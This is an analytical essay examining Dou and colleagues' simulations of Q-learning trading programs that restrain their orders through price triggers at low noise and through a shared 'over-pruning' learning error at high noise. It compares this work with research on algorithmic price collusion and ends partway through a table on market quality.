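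The discount factor of 0.95 stands for frequent trading, but Dou and colleagues did not make each period's price noisier to match. Suppose each period is divided into shorter ones, so that the orders of speculators and information-insensitive investors shrink in proportion to its length, while noise trading risk shrinks only with the square root of its length. Dividing each period of the low-noise market by 100 then reduces the best cheat from 625 standard deviations to 62.5, which is still unmistakable. Periods would have to be several million times shorter before price triggers could no longer sustain any restraint, so the impossibility result applies to the low-noise market only if trading becomes enormously faster.

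The trading limits derived here all assume that punishment means a return to competitive trading, as in Dou and colleagues' definition. A harsher punishment, in which speculators trade so aggressively that they earn less than under competition, would be a stronger deterrent. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti showed in 1986 that the best symmetric collusive schemes for firms use price wars of this kind. Proposition 3.1 does not settle whether such punishments could sustain some restraint in the high-noise market.

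Laboratory experiments with people support parts of this theory. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had players choose output repeatedly and varied how long they had to wait before changing it. Quick reactions no longer helped players collude once prices were noisy. In another experiment, *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, players' ability to monitor rivals was a key factor in whether they colluded, and their behavior fitted permanent price wars better than the temporary ones in Green and Porter's model.

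The theory explains when restraint can last, but not how it begins. Many combinations of η, ω and T can sustain restraint in the same market, and competitive trading in every period is always an equilibrium too. Speculators would have to settle on the same scheme without communicating. Green and Porter accepted that a trigger price could arise spontaneously, but thought the scheme was complex enough that an explicit agreement was the more natural assumption.

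## How algorithms learn price triggers when noise is low

In the low-noise market (ξ = 500, σu = 0.1), the learning programs behave much as if they had agreed on a scheme, though they have no means of doing so. Over 1,000 sessions, the average Δ was about 0.75. Dou and colleagues class nearly all of these sessions as collusion through price triggers, in which the programs trade gently after ordinary prices and aggressively after prices that have moved too far.

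In the worked example, a Δ of 0.75 corresponds to orders of about 146 units, halfway between the two benchmarks. Random orders would score almost as high, so better evidence comes from how the programs reach that Δ and how they respond when something disturbs the price.

### From random orders to a trigger

In a July 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues explained the learning with a stripped-down market. There is no noise, the asset's value never changes, and each program chooses between a gentle and an aggressive order. The price stays mild only if both trade gently. The market's equations can supply numbers for this example. Let the asset always be worth one unit more than average, and let the two orders be the cartel's 125 units and the competitive 167. A program then earns the following in one period:

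| Program's order | Rival trades gently | Rival trades aggressively |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle (125) | 62.5 | 52.1 |
| Aggressive (167) | 69.4 | 55.6 |

At first, both programs pick orders at random. Against a random rival, the aggressive order earns 62.5 on average and the gentle one 57.3, so the aggressive order gets the higher entry in the table. If the rival stayed random forever, trading aggressively in every period would be worth 62.5/0.05, or 1,250.

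As exploration fades, the rival stops trading at random. Both programs start to exploit what they have learned by trading aggressively, and each now earns only 55.6. The entry for the aggressive order falls towards 55.6/0.05, or 1,111. This happens after mild prices as well as strong ones, because the programs also respond to a mild price with aggressive orders, which lead to a strong price again in the next period.

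Meanwhile, a program revises the entry for the gentle order only when it tries that order, so this entry falls more slowly. Eventually the aggressive entry drops below it, and the program switches to trading gently. If the rival is still aggressive, the gentle order earns only 52.1 and its entry falls too. But if both programs trade gently after a mild price, each earns 62.5 and the next price is mild again. As this repeats, the gentle entry climbs to 1,250. Dou and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop that keeps the market in the states where gentle trading pays.

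Strong prices still occur, because one program or the other occasionally explores. Suppose a second random order keeps the price strong for another period. The program that trades aggressively then earns more than the one that trades gently, until both find the aggressive order best. Once the learning has settled, the table looks like this:

| Last price | Entry for gentle order | Entry for aggressive order |
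|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,250 | 1,125 |
| Strong | 1,108 | 1,111 |

After a mild price, the aggressive order still earns more today, 69.4 instead of 62.5. But it leads to a strong price, which is worth only 1,111, so the total is 69.4 + 0.95 × 1,111, or 1,125. A program that picks the highest entry in each row trades gently after a mild price and aggressively after a strong one, which is a price-trigger strategy.

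None of the four entries refers to the rival. The program has learned that strong prices come before poor profits, and that aggressive orders do slightly better than gentle ones at such times. It does not infer that anyone cheated or intend to punish them. Hao Yang, who discussed the study at a 2025 workshop at the IESE business school, called it mysterious that programs with no model of their opponent match a theory built on strategic reasoning. He also doubted that they had truly "learned" the theory's principles. The table partly explains the match, because the value of the next state already reflects the rival's reaction.

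This process requires exploration. If the programs had traded gently from the start and never explored, they would never have encountered a strong price, and nothing in their tables would have led them to avoid causing one.

Low noise also matters because the two entries differ by only 3.5 after a strong price, about 0.3% of their value, and a program can detect such a small difference only if its profits are steady. A typical noise order changes the profit on 125 units by about 0.03 when noise trading risk is 0.1, and by 25 when the risk is 100.

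The small example does not explain why punishment stops. With only two price levels, aggressive trading always leads to another strong price, so the programs would keep punishing each other forever. In the full simulations, which have 31 price levels and a new asset in each period, they soon return to gentle trading.

### A shock that looks like cheating

To test for a trigger directly, Dou and colleagues let each session settle, then added an unexpected order to the noise traders' total for one period. The order matched the direction of the speculators' own orders, buying on good news and selling on bad, so it changed the price exactly as a rival's excessive order would, although neither program had done anything unusual. They tried four order sizes and averaged 10,000 simulated paths within each session to remove the variation in asset values and noise.

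The sizes are percentages of a program's average order. If the programs trade halfway between the benchmarks, that average is about 113 units over the ten asset values, so the shocks can also be compared with ordinary noise:

| Extra order, as a share of a program's average order | In standard deviations of ordinary noise | Rise in the price's distance from average | Average response in the next period |
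|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2.8 | 0.1% | None |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.3% | More aggressive orders |
| 11.5% | 130 | 5.8% | About the same as for 2.5% |
| 15% | 170 | 7.5% | About the same as for 2.5% |

The programs respond about equally to the 2.5% shock and to the largest shock, which is six times as large. This is consistent with a threshold, because programs that simply traded more the further the price had moved would respond much more strongly to the larger shock.

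The programs' orders rise by a little under 5% on average in the period after the shock. For the 2.5% shock, this pushes the price further from its average than the shock did, while for the two larger shocks the price falls part of the way back. One period later the programs still trade more aggressively than usual, but much less so, and in the period after that they typically stop doing so. Calvano and colleagues found similarly limited punishment and gradual return among their price-setting programs, though the return took longer.

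The programs' memory covers only one past price, but the punishment lasts longer because aggressive orders in one period produce another strong price, which can set off aggressive orders in the next.

The programs' lack of response to the smallest shock is weaker evidence for a threshold than it seems, because they receive the price rounded to the nearest of 31 levels. If these levels are scaled to each asset value, as the list of orders is, they lie about 0.0067 apart for an asset one unit from its average, which corresponds to about 3.3 units of orders. The smallest shock is only about 0.3 units. For eight of the ten asset values, it would usually leave the recorded price unchanged, giving the programs nothing to respond to. The 2.5% shock, at 2.8 units, would change the recorded price in most cases. Some of the threshold may therefore come from rounding rather than from what the programs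 learned.

### Forcing one program to cheat

In a further experiment, Dou and colleagues made one of the two programs trade more aggressively for one period than it had learned to. The price moved further in the direction of the news. The deviating program earned more than usual and the other earned less, as in the worked example of a speculator who leaves the cartel.

In the next period, both programs traded aggressively, by about the same amount on average, and both earned less than usual. The program that deviated takes part in its own punishment because its state does not include its own last order. Both programs face the same strong price, and each places the order with the highest entry for that price. Trading aggressively is also the best the deviating program can do if the other is about to trade aggressively.

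Together with the extra profit, this meets Dou and colleagues' definition of a collusive equilibrium. The joint response also fits price-trigger theory, since traders cannot tell from the price who cheated.

### Taking away the last price

If the trigger sustains the extra profit, programs that cannot observe the last price should lose it. Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' state and left the rest of the market unchanged. Δ fell to "roughly zero" (July 2024 draft).

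This result is more convincing than the original Δ of 0.75, because random orders would score about 0.68. The programs could reach zero only by learning to trade at close to the competitive level, so neither the list of orders nor the starting tables produce high profits by themselves. Without the last price, a program's order does not affect its next state. No later loss then offsets the extra profit from an aggressive order today, and both programs end up competing.

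Removing the price also shrinks each program's table from 46,500 entries to 1,500, so the program tries each entry about 31 times as often. This extra practice alone might make the programs more competitive. Replacing the price with a random number that also had 31 levels would have kept the table the same size and separated the effect of practice from the effect of losing the price. The shock experiments avoid this problem because they leave the trained tables unchanged, and they show directly that the programs respond to the price.

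### How closely the programs match the theory

For comparison, Dou and colleagues calculated how rational speculators with a price-trigger strategy would respond to the same disturbances of the price. The result looks very similar, but all three parameters of the strategy were free, and they chose each one to reproduce something the programs had done:

| Parameter | Value | What it was chosen to match |
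|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of punishment, T | 2 periods | How long the programs punished |
| Threshold, ω | 2.826 standard deviations | An average Δ of about 0.75 |
| Probability of punishment, η | 0.327 | Extra orders in the period after the largest shock |

The theory therefore predicts the overall pattern, in which small disturbances have no effect and all large ones have the same effect, but not the close agreement in the length and strength of punishment.

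The value of η also implies that the average punishment is mild. A full return to competitive trading would raise orders by about 14%, from 146 to 167 units, and the programs raise them by about a third of that. Either they return fully to competition in about a third of cases or they make a smaller adjustment in most cases, but the average over sessions does not show which.

Rational speculators would need an η of at least 0.71 to sustain the full cartel order with two periods of punishment. The programs can collude with a lower η because they cut their orders only halfway to the cartel level. When an asset's value is one unit from average, a trader who cheats gains at most about 2.0 from an order of 146 units, compared with 7.8 from the cartel order. With the fitted values, the expected loss from punishment is about 2.1, just enough to deter cheating from 146 units.

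This average punishment would be too small to deter cheating on assets with bigger news. At the most extreme of the ten asset values, cheating gains a program at most a little over 5, but the expected punishment still costs it only about 2. Unless the programs punish harder than average after such assets, one of them could gain by trading aggressively whenever the news is extreme.

This affects whether the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no trader can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dou and colleagues describe it as approximately Nash because, in their numerical tests, no program would have done better with a "local deviation", a small change to what it had learned. These tests do not rule out gains from larger changes. The researchers also say that the outcome does not fully meet the stricter standard used in their theory, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every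 speculator's plan to be its best choice even in situations that never arise. A learning program can easily fall short of this standard because, once it stops exploring, its entries for prices that no longer occur stay the same, whether or not they are correct.

### How often punishment would happen

In Green and Porter's theory, price wars keep breaking out even though nobody cheats, but trained programs in the low-noise market would rarely have a reason to start one.

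Noise alone would push the price past the fitted threshold of 2.826 standard deviations about once in 420 periods. With η at 0.327, punishment would follow about once in 1,300 periods. The programs' real threshold is probably higher, since they did not respond on average to a shock of 2.8 standard deviations. If it were 5 standard deviations, noise would cross it about once in 3.5 million periods. If it were 28, the size of the smallest shock that did bring a response, noise would effectively never cross it. The exact rate is hard to estimate because prices are rounded, and very little noise can move a price to a different level if it is already near the boundary.

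Dou and colleagues describe the trained programs as trading gently most of the time and occasionally reverting to aggressive trading. Based on these figures, these reversions could be anything from uncommon to practically absent. The experiments show that the programs would punish a large enough price move by trading aggressively, but noise in this market seldom or never moves the price that far.

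Punishment occurs mainly during training. When each program still explores in 1% of periods, one of the two places a random order about once every 50 periods, and some of these orders are aggressive enough to produce a strong price. Most punishment stops as exploration fades, but the entries that make a program avoid strong prices remain in its table.

### Patience and noise

In theory, triggers work less well for traders who give little weight to the future. Dou and colleagues varied the discount factor ρ from 0.05 to 0.95 in the low-noise market and found that Δ rises with ρ. Their spring 2025 slides present this result under the heading "Folk Theorem", the name for a family of game theory results showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain many cooperative outcomes in a repeated game.

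The market's equations indicate roughly how strong the effect should be if the speculators always detect a cheat and punish it with the fitted T and η. The highest Δ the speculators can then sustain on assets one unit from average is about 0.06 at a discount factor of 0.05, 0.49 at 0.5 and 0.78 at 0.95. The last figure is close to the 0.75 that the programs reach.

The effect of patience also weakens the concern that the programs show restraint only because they learn a large table poorly. Changing ρ does not change the number of entries, the list of orders or the noise, so if poor learning were the only cause, there would be no obvious reason for restraint to grow with patience.

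As noise trading risk rises within the low-noise range, Δ falls and fewer sessions end with a price trigger. Dou and colleagues find that triggers remain the main mechanism up to a log σu of about 1. This is a noise trading risk of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural, as their two baseline markets imply. By a log σu of 3, or a risk of about 20, a mechanism that does not rely on the last price has largely replaced price triggers.

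In theory, rational speculators could sustain the full cartel order up to a risk of about 32, but the programs stop using triggers well below that level. Rounding is one likely reason. At a risk of 2.7, a typical noise order moves the price by about 0.005, which is most of the distance between two recorded levels, so noise often changes the price that the programs receive. Rational speculators also know how the noise is distributed and can choose the best threshold for it, whereas the programs have to find a useful pattern by trial and error.

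### How much depends on the settings

Two settings of the algorithm also affect whether the programs find a trigger: the forgetting rate, α, and the speed at which exploration fades, β. In the low-noise market, Δ ranges from about 0.2 to 0.8 across the 16 combinations of α and β reported in a March 2025 draft (Dou et al., 2025). It is highest when a low forgetting rate is combined with slow fading, or a high one with fast fading. At the baseline α of 0.01, Δ is about 0.7 with the baseline β, but only about 0.3 if exploration fades ten times faster or slower.

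The July 2024 draft explains that a program that explores for a long time needs a low forgetting rate to retain what it learned early. When exploration is short, a low rate leaves the table close to its starting values, so the exploration is wasted.

Dou et al. call the programs' profits "robustly high" across these 16 combinations, which is generous, since Δ is 0.4 or less in 11 of them. The programs earn more than they would under competition in all 16, but strong coordination through price triggers requires settings that suit each other.

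The two programs do not need identical settings, however, as long as one has a low forgetting rate. With β at its baseline, if one program uses a forgetting rate of 0.01 and the other uses 0.05 or 0.1, each still reaches a Δ of about 0.7 or 0.8. If both use 0.05 or both use 0.1, Δ drops to about 0.3.

Programs can also find suitable settings on their own. In an experiment in the July 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues added a second layer of Q-learning to each program, which chose among forgetting rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 based on the profits each produced. In 957 of 1,000 low-noise sessions, both programs settled on 0.01, the most profitable combination for both. This took a great deal of practice, because each program had to keep its chosen rate for ten million trading periods before it could revise it.

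## How a shared learning error restrains trading when noise is high

At a noise trading risk of 100, even rational speculators could not use price triggers to sustain any restraint, because the last price contains so little information about anyone's orders. Yet the programs still earn more than they would under competition. Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning bias, the tendency of a program to permanently stop placing aggressive orders after bad luck. They nickname the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning bias "artificial stupidity".

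### How bad luck removes an aggressive order

Suppose again that an asset is worth one unit more than average and price impact is 0.002, and that both programs have come to order 140 units. Each then earns 61.6 on average. If one switched to 167 units while the other stayed at 140, it would earn 64.4. Its most profitable order would be 180 units, which would earn 64.8, a gain of 3.2, but the largest available order is about 171.

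A program has to learn these differences from its own profits, which noise traders make erratic. A typical noise order of 100 units moves the price by 0.2. This changes the profit on 167 units by about 33, ten times the gain from the best reply.

Since the last price is of so little use, the next period is worth about the same whatever the program orders now. The entries for two orders therefore differ only by the program's estimates of this period's profit. With a forgetting rate α of 0.01, each estimate is a running average that gives the newest profit a weight of 1%. This average keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single profit, or 0.071 × 33, about 2.4. Even after millions of trades, the estimate is only as accurate as a plain average of 199 of them. If the program always used the 167-unit order, its estimate for that order would be below 61.6 about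 12% of the time.

Now suppose that noise traders happen to buy alongside the program more often than usual, and the estimate for 167 units slips from 64.4 to 61.0. The program switches to 140 units. It revises only the entry for the order it places, so the low estimate stays in the table. Good luck has no such lasting effect:

| Luck with the 167-unit order | Estimate (true average 64.4) | Order the program uses next | What then happens to the estimate |
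|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 61.0 | 140 | Stays at 61.0 |
| Good | 67.8 | 167 | Returns towards 64.4, on average halfway after 69 trades |

The estimate for a smaller order can also fall by chance. If the estimate for 140 units falls below 61.0, the program goes back to 167 units and may learn that they are better. But each time the program abandons an order, it leaves a low estimate behind, so the estimate for the order now in use must fall lower before the program switches again. The program stays longest with orders whose estimates rarely fall far. This favors small orders, because a noise order changes the profit on 125 units by only three quarters as much as the profit on 167.

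Dou and colleagues write that after an adverse shock the algorithm often treats an aggressive order as a "disastrous action". At the baseline forgetting rate, a single shock cannot cause this. A noise order of 200 units, twice the typical size, lowers the profit on an order of 167 units by 67 but lowers the algorithm's estimate of that order's value by only 0.67. Only a shock of more than eight standard deviations would erase the order's advantage of 2.8 at once, so the damage has to come from a series of moderately adverse shocks.

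Random exploration could correct the low estimate, but only slowly. Each random trial removes 1% of the error on average and adds new noise of about 0.33. The average entry gets about 430 random trials over a whole run, most of them early. By the time the programs explore in 10% of periods, only about 43 trials per entry remain, enough to remove about a third of the error. When they explore in 1% of periods, about four remain.

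Besides noise trading, error comes from the next asset, which may offer a large profit or almost none and so affects the value of the next state. By the updating formula, this adds an error of about 4 to every entry, more than noise trading does. But this error is the same for small and large orders, and it is just as large in the low-noise market, where programs that could not see the last price ended up competing, with Δ near zero. Random profits therefore do not seem to produce restraint unless the randomness grows with the size of the order.

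Dou and colleagues compare the result to risk aversion. The algorithm ends up avoiding risky orders because it stops collecting evidence on an order after losses but continues after gains. This happens even though nobody programmed it to avoid risk and its formula gives equal weight to gains and losses of the same size.

### The effect of the forgetting rate

A higher forgetting rate makes the bias worse, because each estimate then depends on fewer trades. For the 167-unit order at a noise trading risk of 100, the formulas give:

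| Forgetting rate α | Equivalent number of trades averaged | Lasting error in the estimate | Fall after one noise order of 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

At a rate of 0.1, one bad trade can indeed be enough to make the program drop the order.

In simulations from the July 2024 draft by Dou and colleagues, Δ also falls steadily as α falls, however fast exploration fades. At the baseline speed, Δ is 0.81 when both programs use an α of 0.1 and 0.31 when both use 0.001. But in the low-noise market, a higher α often lowers Δ.

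These two figures also help to rule out the simpler explanation that the programs learned nothing. Random orders would score about 0.68, so a similar Δ in a very noisy market could reflect a lack of learning. Programs with the high forgetting rate score higher, which suggests that they favour small orders. Programs with the low rate score much lower, so they must have learned to trade more aggressively. For scores close to 0.68, Δ alone cannot distinguish a bias against large orders from a failure to learn.

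### An error that pays when both traders make it

A trader who undervalues large orders loses money by it, whatever the other trader does. Let a biased trader always order 140 units, and let an unbiased one choose the most profitable order against its rival. On an asset one unit above average, they earn:

| | Rival is biased | Rival is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Biased trader earns | 61.6 | 50.4 |
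| Unbiased trader earns | 64.8 | 55.6 |

Correcting the error raises a trader's own profit by 3.2 if the rival is biased and by 5.2 if the rival is unbiased. But two biased traders each earn 6.0 more than two unbiased ones. Each benefits from the other's mistake because a biased rival buys less, which keeps the price lower. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players end up worse off when each makes the choice that is best for itself.

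The programs don't have to err at the same moment for their shared error to restrain trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading, notes that markets can produce efficient prices even when individual traders are naive, but that the argument for this assumes their errors are independent. In the trading simulations, even programs with independent luck would tend to err in the same direction, because each one's profits on large orders are less steady.

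In their July 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues also tested whether the programs would stop making the error if they could. They added a second layer of Q-learning, which chooses each program's forgetting rate, and ran the experiment in the high-noise market. A program could raise its own profit by choosing the lowest available rate, 0.001, while the other kept a higher one. If the two chose only once, both would choose 0.001. But none of the 1,000 sessions ended with both programs at that rate. In 710 sessions both settled on 0.01, and in 272 both settled on 0.1. When the researchers fixed one program's rate at 0.001, the other always learned to use 0.001 too.

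This second layer may well rely on something like a price trigger. It scores each forgetting rate by the average profit over ten million trading periods, which removes almost all the noise in individual trades. It also stores the average profit from the previous round, which would fall if the rival switched to a lower rate. The programs could thus respond to each other's choice of rate even though they cannot detect each other's orders. Dou and colleagues point out that in theory only repeated play can sustain the higher rates.

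### Beliefs that experience never corrects

The high-noise outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, since either program could earn more by trading harder. Dou and colleagues instead use the experience-based equilibrium, a concept from a 2012 paper by Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes. It has three conditions:

1. The market keeps returning to the same set of states.
2. In each of these states, every player takes the action it rates highest, even if some of its ratings are wrong.
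3. The ratings of the actions that players actually take match the average results of those actions.

The third condition does not cover actions that the programs never take. In the example, a program that rates 140 units correctly at 61.6 and 167 units wrongly at 61.0 can go on ordering 140 forever, because it never orders 167 and so gets no result that would correct the error.

In Proposition 3.2, Dou and colleagues state that a collusive equilibrium of this kind exists at every level of noise trading risk σu and every value of ξ, the responsiveness of the information-insensitive investors. It can sustain any trading intensity from the cartel level up to, but not including, the competitive level. The only condition is that the speculators undervalue aggressive trading enough.

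This is a much weaker result than the one for price triggers. It shows that wrong beliefs can keep traders at almost any degree of restraint, but not that a learning program will form them. By the same logic, traders who undervalued small orders could get stuck trading more aggressively than under competition. The prediction of restraint comes from how Q-learning handles bad luck, and the equilibrium concept explains only why the resulting error lasts.

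To make the theory more specific, Dou and colleagues describe one form of bias, an excessive aversion to noise trading risk. A speculator who trades with intensity χ, ordering χ units for each unit of news, acts as if this cost an extra

(ς/2)χ²σu²

where ς measures the strength of the aversion. With two speculators and a fixed price line, each then orders 1/(3λ + ςσu²) units per unit of news. They trade at the cartel level when ς = λ/σu². In the high-noise market, this requires a ς of only 0.0000002. In the low-noise market, it requires 0.2, a million times as much. So although the proposition covers both markets, only in the high-noise market is a small aversion enough.

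This version of the bias leads to testable predictions (Proposition 3.4). Δ should rise with noise trading risk, fall as the number of speculators grows and not change with the discount factor ρ.

### How the programs behaved in the high-noise market

Dou and colleagues repeated their experiments with trained programs at a noise trading risk of 100. This time the programs did not react to any of the four unexpected noise orders.

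The absence of a reaction in the high-noise market is weaker evidence than it appears, because the shocks were small relative to the noise. The largest shock was about 17 units, which is 170 times the typical noise order in the low-noise market but only 0.17 times in the high-noise market. It was also slightly smaller than the gap between two adjacent recorded price levels, which corresponds to about 19 units of orders at high noise. Programs that responded only to very large price moves could have shown almost no average reaction to shocks of this size.

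The researchers then forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more than usual and the other earned less, as in the low-noise market. In the next period, however, the first program returned to its usual order, and the other traded as before instead of punishing the deviation. The first program did not learn from its extra profit; with a forgetting rate of 0.01, one good result could hardly have changed its table.

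Varying the discount factor, ρ, provides a better test because it does not depend on the size of a shock. A threat of punishment works only if traders care about future profits. Dou and colleagues varied ρ from 0.05 to 0.95 and found that Δ rose with ρ in the low-noise market but changed little in the high-noise market. In their July 2024 draft, they mention a slight rise in high-noise profits at ρ above 0.65. But in the high-noise market, even programs that put almost no weight on the next period restrained their trading, which a threat of future punishment cannot explain.

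Adding speculators lowers Δ, as predicted. Dou and colleagues explain that each member of a larger group has more to gain from trading aggressively, while the learning error stays in proportion to the order. According to the equations, the best deviation in a full cartel of two gains 7.8, and the lasting error in its estimated profit is about 2.7. In a cartel of nine, the gain is 24.7 and the error is about 2.0.

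### The U-shaped curve

Dou and colleagues ran the simulations with log σu from −5 to 5, or noise trading risks from about 0.007 to 148. As noise increased, the average Δ first fell and then rose, staying between 0 and 1 throughout.

| log σu | Noise trading risk | Main mechanism | Effect of more noise on Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1 | Up to 2.7 | Price triggers | Lowers it |
| About 1 to 3 | 2.7 to 20 | Changes from triggers to over-pruning | Δ passes its low point |
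| Above about 3 | Above 20 | Over-pruning | Raises it |

The boundaries are approximate. The July 2024 draft puts the end of the trigger range at a log σu of 2, a risk of about 7.4. The researchers classified the mechanism in each session by how the trained programs reacted to disturbances, so a session in which the programs merely failed to react could count as over-pruning.

A rough calculation shows why the curve rises on the right. Suppose two programs can keep their orders below the competitive level of 167 units as long as the most either could gain by deviating is no larger than the lasting error in the estimate for 167 units. At the baseline forgetting rate, this gives a Δ of about 0.17 at a noise trading risk of 2.7, 0.43 at 20 and 0.80 at 100. Even a small error has a noticeable effect because deviating gains little when orders are only slightly below the competitive level. If both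 programs order 157 units instead of 167, neither can gain more than about 0.45 by changing its order.

This rule predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. At a risk of 100, it predicts a Δ of about 0.52 for a forgetting rate of 0.001 and 1.0 for a rate of 0.1, compared with 0.31 and 0.81 in the simulations. It also suggests that over-pruning should be weaker on assets with bigger news, because the gain from a deviation grows with the square of the news, while the error grows only in proportion to it.

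### Do the runs at ξ = 5 test Kyle's market?

Dou and colleagues argue that over-pruning also becomes the main mechanism when there are few information-insensitive investors, however much noise trading there is. They reason that the market then resembles the one in Kyle's model, so speculators have to trade cautiously and noise dominates the price. To test this, they set ξ to 5 and again forced one program to trade aggressively for a period. At noise trading risks of both 0.1 and 100, the other program did not react and the first returned to its usual order.

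This matches the high-noise results, but the explanation does not fit the pricing rule in these runs. The rule still puts a weight of only 0.4% on Kyle's efficient price, so the market maker mostly balances orders, as it does at ξ = 500.

The scale changes because price impact is a hundred times larger, which makes the speculators' orders and profits a hundredth of what they were. Apart from scale and that 0.4%, a market with ξ = 5 and a given noise trading risk is the same as a market with ξ = 500 and a hundred times that risk. For example, each program's reported profit was about 0.54 at ξ = 5 and a noise trading risk of 2, a hundredth of the roughly 54 it earned in the main high-noise market.

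The two tests therefore correspond to noise trading risks of 10 and 10,000 at ξ = 500. The first has a log σu of 2.3, inside the range where the programs are already giving up price triggers. Rational speculators could still use triggers there, so the failure comes from the way the programs learn. The second is far past the right end of the U-shaped curve. A typical noise order in that market moves the price by 20, while the asset's value has a standard deviation of one, so the programs can probably learn very little.

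These runs confirm that over-pruning replaces triggers when noise is larger relative to the speculators' orders, but they provide little evidence about markets with efficient prices. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* nevertheless lists persistence "even in efficient markets" as a feature of the second mechanism. Proposition 3.2 covers such markets in theory, but a simulation would need a ξ well below 0.32, or a larger θ, to test it.

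The mechanism might well survive that test. In Kyle's market with two competing speculators, a typical noise order changes a speculator's profit on typical news by about 1.4 times the expected profit, compared with only 0.6 times in the main high-noise market. A program would therefore have even more trouble estimating its profits in Kyle's market. But the effect on profits could be small, because the market maker there would make the price line steeper once the programs held back, and restraint would add only about 6% to their joint profit.

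### High prices without punishment in product markets

Researchers had already found similar effects among programs that set prices for goods. Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied firms that experiment with their own price but cannot see their rival's. Each firm's sales depend on both prices, so it cannot separate the effect of its rival's price from random variation in demand. If the two prices happen to rise together, each firm loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone. It then concludes that customers care less about price than they really do, and charges too much.

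Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza called a related effect "spontaneous coupling". As *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) summarises it, programs that learn side by side make correlated estimation errors, and these errors keep prices high without any punishment.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines where the correlation comes from. According to the paper, earlier models needed an explicit link between the firms, such as experiments that happened to coincide or one firm imitating the other's price. When firms in those models experimented independently, prices went to the competitive level. The paper shows that prices can begin to move together even with independent experiments, if firms repeatedly estimate demand and then set the price that looks best.

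Other studies found that better learning removes the effect. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which programs that learned only from the price they charged ended up with high prices, while programs that also learned what every other price would have earned ended up with competitive ones.

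The same remedy should work against over-pruning. A trader who knows the price impact can calculate after each period what a larger order would have earned. If the program used this to update all its entries, its estimate for an aggressive order would no longer stay low just because it had stopped placing that order. Dou and colleagues let each program update only the entry for the order it placed, since updating the others requires knowing how the market works. Professional traders do estimate their price impact, so over-pruning may be less common in practice.

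Dou and colleagues say that the earlier studies mostly relied on simplified algorithms, whereas their own programs have a memory and can learn price triggers in other conditions. The difference is real but small in the high-noise market, where, by their own account, the programs behave almost as if they had no memory, much like the simpler algorithms. The cause of the error is newer. Programs in the trading simulations misjudge large orders because the profits from those orders vary more, whereas a firm in Hansen and colleagues' market misjudges its customers because its rival's price is hidden.

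### Whether to call it collusion

The dispute over the name is partly about whether collusion requires punishment. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, in which a firm gets its rival to charge high prices by rewarding and punishing it. Under this definition, high prices among programs without memory are only "spurious" collusion, a term from Calvano and colleagues. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* adds that the threat of punishment must be credible, meaning that carrying it out is the best choice when the time comes. Over-pruning is not collusion under these definitions because the programs neither reward nor punish each other.

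Over-pruning meets Dou and colleagues' broader definition of collusion, which requires only that traders earn extra profits and are tempted to deviate in a way that would hurt the others. They accept that it may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terminology, but argue that it is as robust as the price trigger and has largely the same effects on the market. Goldstein (2026) still described both mechanisms as collusion in slides for a European Central Bank forum.

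Some critics would not call the behavior collusion even if it involved punishment. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, while the study itself rules out any agreement, communication or intent. His objection applies equally to price triggers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports the computer scientist Jason Hartline’s view that some high prices are better described as non-competitive behavior by individual firms.

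That description suits over-pruning well. The broad definition usefully covers everything that harms other traders in the same way, but it includes cases that few people would call collusion. For example, two traders who each settled on a moderate order by drawing lots, and never tried another, would meet both conditions. Calling over-pruning a shared learning error avoids this problem and makes clear that the way each program learns would have to change.

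The narrower definition is also hard to apply. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* cites a finding by Epivent and Lambin that pricing programs punish price increases as well as price cuts, even when they have learned to charge less than the competitive price. An aggressive reaction to a deviation therefore does not prove that it serves to protect high profits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes research showing that programs can produce the familiar pattern of deviation, reaction and recovery without a true punishment scheme. A complete test would have to check every possible deviation. The researchers managed this for two prices but found it impossible for 15, which is also the number of orders available to each trading program.

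## What prices and liquidity lose, and which traders pay

Price triggers and over-pruning both make the speculators' combined order smaller than it would be under competition, so the price moves less far towards the asset's value. Goldstein says that collusion through either mechanism comes with lower liquidity and less informative prices. The size of the loss and who bears it depend on the amount of noise trading and on whether the market maker changes the price line when the speculators trade less.

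### Three measures of market quality

Dou and colleagues use three measures:

- Price informativeness is the variance of the speculators' total order divided by the variance of the noise traders' total order. It compares signal with noise in the order flow that the market maker sees.
- Mispricing is |E(p|v) − v|, the distance between an asset's value and the average price of assets with that value. Averaging removes the price moves that noise traders cause.
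- Liquidity is the inverse of the change in the market maker's inventory, long or short, when noise traders order one more unit. A market is liquid in this sense if the market maker can handle an extra order without holding much more of the asset.

The price is a linear function of total orders, so it contains exactly as much information as they do. If the informativeness ratio is R, the price explains a share R/(R + 1) of the variance of the asset's value. At a ratio of 1, half of the variance remains after someone sees the price, and at a ratio of 9, a tenth remains.

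The model's equations give these values for the worked example, which has two speculators and a price impact of 0.002. The middle column corresponds to the level the programs reached in the low-noise market.

| | Competition | Δ = 0.75 | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined order per unit of news | 333 | 292 | 250 |
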